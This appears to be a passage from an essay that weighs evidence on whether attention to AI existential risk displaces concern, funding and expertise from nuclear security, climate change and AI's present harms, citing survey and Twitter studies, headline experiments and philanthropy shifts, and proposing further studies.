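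Jecker and colleagues give a better example of diversion when they discuss longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They report that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its leading defenders, concedes that it favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. This could increase or reduce funding for nuclear security, depending on whether donors think a nuclear war could end humanity.

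In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI might displace other concerns. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study every danger, and funders have to choose. Public discussion also settles on a few subjects, because people take cues from one another about what matters. Richards and colleagues conclude that making extinction by AI a global priority "seems likely to distract our attention" from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They compare AI with asteroids, which society spends relatively little on deflecting because an impact is unlikely and a major effort would take resources from more pressing problems. They accept some research on extinction by AI and object only to ranking that risk alongside nuclear war and climate change.

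This argument makes a trade-off plausible, but it doesn't show what attention to AI would displace. People might otherwise have spent the time on sport, not on nuclear weapons or climate change. The comparison with asteroids also depends on how likely the danger is, and much of the dispute about distraction comes from disagreement over that likelihood. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is extremely unlikely will regard any attention to it as wasted, even if it takes nothing from nuclear policy. But someone who puts the risk at 10% might think some money should move from other causes to work on AI risk.

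Some critics say that talk of extinction fed the hype and investment around AI, and so distracted people from its present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation that reverses the cause and effect, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

### How concern about several risks might grow together

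Jecker and colleagues also suggest that the best strategy may be indirect, such as strengthening international institutions and building trust between countries, which would help against nuclear war, climate change and AI alike. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is a small example, since it dealt with both AI and nuclear war. Jecker and colleagues also note that misinformation can reduce support for climate policy. If AI makes misinformation easier to produce, people who care about the climate have a reason to care about AI.

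Concern about one danger might also increase concern about another. The 2023 film *Oppenheimer* encouraged comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb. Anyone who warns that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons also reminds the audience of the nuclear danger.

Events that year allow a rough check of a related claim, that fear of extinction by AI crowds out concern about AI's present harms. Within ten weeks in the spring, campaigners published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement. If the claim were right, interest in present harms should then have fallen. Most of the available indicators went the other way:

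- Google searches for well-known critics of present harms, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute were about as common during and after that spring as before, or more common.
- These critics seem to have gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
- In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled.
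- President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers.

The results are more mixed in a simple statistical model of the search data that adjusts for general interest in AI, on the assumption that this interest affects searches about both existential risk and present harms. After this adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about existential risk goes with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other subjects, the link is too weak to distinguish from zero.

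None of this is strong evidence. Interest in AI's present harms could have fallen without showing in the indicators if something else raised it that year, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so an effect on funding could have appeared later. The indicators also cover two kinds of concern about the same technology. Someone who reads about extinction by AI may well go on to read about biased AI, but has less reason to go on to read about climate change.

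Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks neither public opinion nor policy has borne it out. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

### The finite pool of worry

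The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people cope with bad events by drawing on a limited emotional reserve, which takes time to refill. This would explain why people often prefer two losses to happen on different days. Elke Weber, now a psychologist at Princeton, applied the idea to public dangers. She hypothesized that people have a finite pool of worry, so their concern about one threat falls when their concern about another rises.

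If Weber is right, a successful campaign about AI would make people less worried about nuclear war and climate change, even if newspapers covered all three as much as before. The limit would be on how much people can worry, so more journalists or longer news bulletins wouldn't remove it.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the early evidence. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about the climate became less concerned about politics. After the 2008 financial crisis, concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States. After Japan's earthquake and nuclear accident in 2011, people grew more concerned about some dangers and less about others. These studies fit the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, but they don't establish it, because a recession also changes what politicians and newspapers talk about.

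### Climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic allowed a much better test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and for reasons unrelated to public opinion about the climate. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares a survey of 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 with the answers 1,858 of them gave to the same questions in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Because the same people answered twice, a change in their average answer couldn't come from a change in who took part.

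Views on climate change had barely changed. Answers to three of four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more likely to accept that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% of people chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. In the United Kingdom alone, the figures were 42% and 43%.

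Public discussion changed a great deal. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the researchers, had earlier found that the 2008 recession did displace concern about the climate. She and her colleagues suggest that climate change became a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the following decade. That is plausible, but the study has limits. School strikes and a new emissions law might have raised concern in 2019 and hidden a later fall, although only 3% of respondents said that they or a family member had joined a strike. A third of the original sample didn't answer the second survey. The questions were also about how serious or real the threat was, and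 people can still believe that climate change is serious while feeling less anxious about it.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) studied the United States, Italy and China, asking people directly about worry and measuring attention separately. Weber was one of the researchers, so the study was partly a test of her own hypothesis. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

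Their detailed results, in a supplement to the earlier version, show that as daily COVID-19 cases increased, people thought slightly less about terrorism, but their worry about it hardly changed. Worry about the economy and jobs rose clearly, probably because people were losing their jobs because of the pandemic. Worry about climate change also rose, but only about a sixth as much. Terrorism may be the closest comparison to nuclear war, since both are man-made threats with no direct link to a virus.

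Political scientists Smirnov and Hsieh reached a different conclusion in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), after studying nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. This happened even though more people were using Twitter and there were more wildfires in the United States and more hurricanes in the Atlantic. Smirnov and Hsieh regard the milder emotions as further support for a finite pool of worry.

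Tweets record only what people choose to say in public, however, and the most anxious people may have spent 2020 tweeting about the virus. The remaining tweets about the climate would then sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried. The title of Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) therefore goes further than the evidence. Surveys are a better guide to private worry, and they mostly show little change. Worry about the climate did fall slightly in Norway, but the hypothesis would predict that the people whose worry fell were especially worried about catching COVID-19, and they weren't.

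The evidence that people paid less attention is much more consistent. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate change links fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in spring 2020, and recovered only briefly during that autumn's wildfires. The effect may wear off. According to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), the association between severe COVID-19 and less worried tweets about the climate was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

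The results on worry are fairly reassuring about AI. Worry about the climate barely changed when COVID-19 killed millions of people and closed schools, so a campaign about AI would probably affect it even less. This reasoning may not extend to nuclear war. If people kept worrying about the climate because they had heard about it for years, worry about nuclear war, which they seldom discuss, could be easier to displace. None of these studies measured concern about nuclear weapons.

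### Climate worry in Ukraine

Błaszczyk and Dyczek tested the hypothesis on people in much greater danger. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine and asked how much the war had changed their lives and how worried they were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change. If people have a finite pool of worry, those hit hardest by the war should have worried least about extreme weather.

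About 56% of people who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. The difference remained after Błaszczyk and Dyczek allowed for sex, age and region. They suggest that a disaster can destroy people's sense that the world is safe and make other dangers easier to imagine.

The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the additional worry. People who are anxious by nature may report high levels of worry on both questions. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the war's damage to the environment. The result still counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which more worry about one danger always means less worry about another.

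Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe experiments in countries outside the war, with conflicting results. In one, Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than people who read only about the climate. In another, thinking about the war in Ukraine didn't reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action. A brief reminder of one crisis can therefore affect support for action on another, but doesn't always.

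### An experiment with headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest direct test of distraction by AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 participants in three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and one read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact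 would be.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

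One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the chance findings that can arise from testing dozens of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, and chance could easily explain it.

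The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction by AI doesn't make people dismiss AI's present harms, at least in the short term. But they compare concerns about different AI risks, and the published results don't cover nuclear war or climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important other societal issues were, but the main article doesn't report the answers. Their data are public, so if those issues included climate change or nuclear war, another researcher could check whether the headlines affected concern about them.

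The participants could also rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a newspaper editor or a foundation has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open questions about funding, expertise and what regulators work on. Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

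### Money and skilled people

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, was for years one of the biggest private funders of nuclear security work. In 2021 it decided to leave nuclear security after an outside evaluation found no clear path to its main goal, eliminating the materials used in nuclear weapons. It made about $30 million in final grants and stopped funding the field in 2023. By common estimates, philanthropic spending on nuclear security fell from roughly $50 million a year to a little over $30 million.

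In November 2023, MacArthur and nine other foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on making AI serve the public, mainly by addressing its present harms. The 2023 campaign about AI risk can't have caused MacArthur's decision to move money out of nuclear security. The foundation made that decision in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and about two years before the extinction statement. MacArthur may have found AI a more promising field than nuclear weapons.

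The table shows how unequal funding is across the three fields. The climate figure comes from the ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks donations for cutting emissions. The other two figures are rougher because people disagree about which grants count.

| Field | Philanthropy per year | Effect of losing $10 million to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $9.3 to $15.8 billion (2023) | A fall of about 0.1% |
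| Nuclear security | A little over $30 million (after MacArthur's exit) | A fall of almost a third |
| AI safety | Roughly $100 million (2024) | – |

Even if every dollar for AI safety had come from climate philanthropy, climate groups would have lost only about 1% of their income. Nuclear security is much more vulnerable, since losing one large donor to AI could seriously damage the field. AI safety funding may also be growing relative to nuclear security funding, because Anthropic went public in November 2026 and employees who worry about AI may now have much more money to give.

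Some funders support work on both AI and nuclear risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on giving, funds work on AI and runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has paid for research on the effects of nuclear war. Some people who came to these organisations because of AI may have gone on to give to nuclear security too. Nobody seems to have measured whether such gains outweigh any money or attention that AI draws away from nuclear security.

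There is clearer evidence of displacement in careers advice. 80,000 Hours, which helps people find work that does a lot of good, had long recommended careers in several fields, including nuclear security. In 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the safe development of advanced AI. It argued that such AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that most of the best careers for doing good now involved AI. It kept its older advice online, but anyone hoping to work on arms control probably gets less help from 80,000 Hours than before.

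Unlike MacArthur when it exited, 80,000 Hours gave AI as the reason for its shift. The size of the shift is hard to judge, because 80,000 Hours advises only a small part of the workforce and many of its readers would never have worked on nuclear weapons. Competition for people is likely to be strongest among policy experts, because someone who knows how to verify a treaty could be useful in both arms control and AI policy. It is likely to be weaker among engineers and scientists, since someone who knows how to train AI models may have little to offer a climate laboratory.

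### Political time and the Doomsday Clock

The British government held a two-day summit on AI safety in November 2023. Three of its four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered harms to democracy, human rights and fairness. This is some evidence that concern about extinction had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. The organisers' explanation was that national governments and existing international talks could deal with present harms better. Neither explanation implies that ministers would have spent those two days on climate change or nuclear weapons without the summit.

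It is also mostly a coincidence that nuclear arms control declined as attention to AI grew. New START expired in February 2026, when governments were paying more attention to AI than ever. But President Putin had suspended Russia's part in the treaty in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine and three months before the extinction statement. Hostility between the United States and Russia explains the failure to replace the treaty much better than a shortage of time does. Leaders could still run short of time in an emergency if they faced two crises at once, as discussed earlier.

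The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has considered these risks together for longer than most organisations. When it introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, its concern was nuclear war. In 2007 it included climate change in its reasons for moving the clock's hands, and it has since added biological threats and AI. It still cited nuclear danger in January 2026, so adding newer dangers has not led it to drop the original one.

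A skeptic could reply that it is easy to add another danger to a symbol. The Bulletin must still decide how much of its annual statement to give each danger, and a journalist with room for one paragraph may mention only the newest. The Clock also has a single setting for all the dangers, so a reader who sees it move forward by four seconds can't tell how much of the change is due to nuclear weapons and how much to AI. That makes it a poor guide to which problem to work on.

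### A study that could decide the matter

Researchers could test whether warnings about AI reduce *worry* about other dangers by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's experiment with different questions. Some participants would read about extinction by AI, some would read about an equally dramatic subject that threatens nobody, and some would read nothing. All would then rate how much nuclear war and climate change worry them, and divide a real donation among groups working on the three risks. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

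Such a study would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had 4,800 people in total. A change that small might still matter if it affected the whole population.

To measure the effect on *media coverage*, researchers need sudden news about AI that is unrelated to climate change or nuclear weapons. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good candidate. They could count stories about nuclear weapons and climate change in the weeks before and after the news broke, then compare them with stories on other subjects. If coverage of everything fell by 10%, AI would have competed with the news in general, but if coverage of nuclear weapons fell by 30% and other coverage by 10%, that would suggest that editors had run AI stories in place of stories about another catastrophic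 risk. A summer heatwave would distort the figures for climate change, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several events. They could measure *political time* the same way, by counting hours of parliamentary debate.

To test whether AI draws money away, researchers could track nuclear and climate grants for several years at foundations that began funding AI safety and at similar ones that didn't. Suppose nuclear grants fell by 20% at the foundations that took up AI and by 15% at the others. The 15% would reflect a general decline in nuclear funding, and AI might account for the remaining five percentage points. Researchers would also have to include new donors who arrived because of AI and then gave to nuclear security, since a study of existing foundations alone would count the losses and miss those gains. They could answer the same question about skilled workers with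 records of where people worked before and after joining the AI field.
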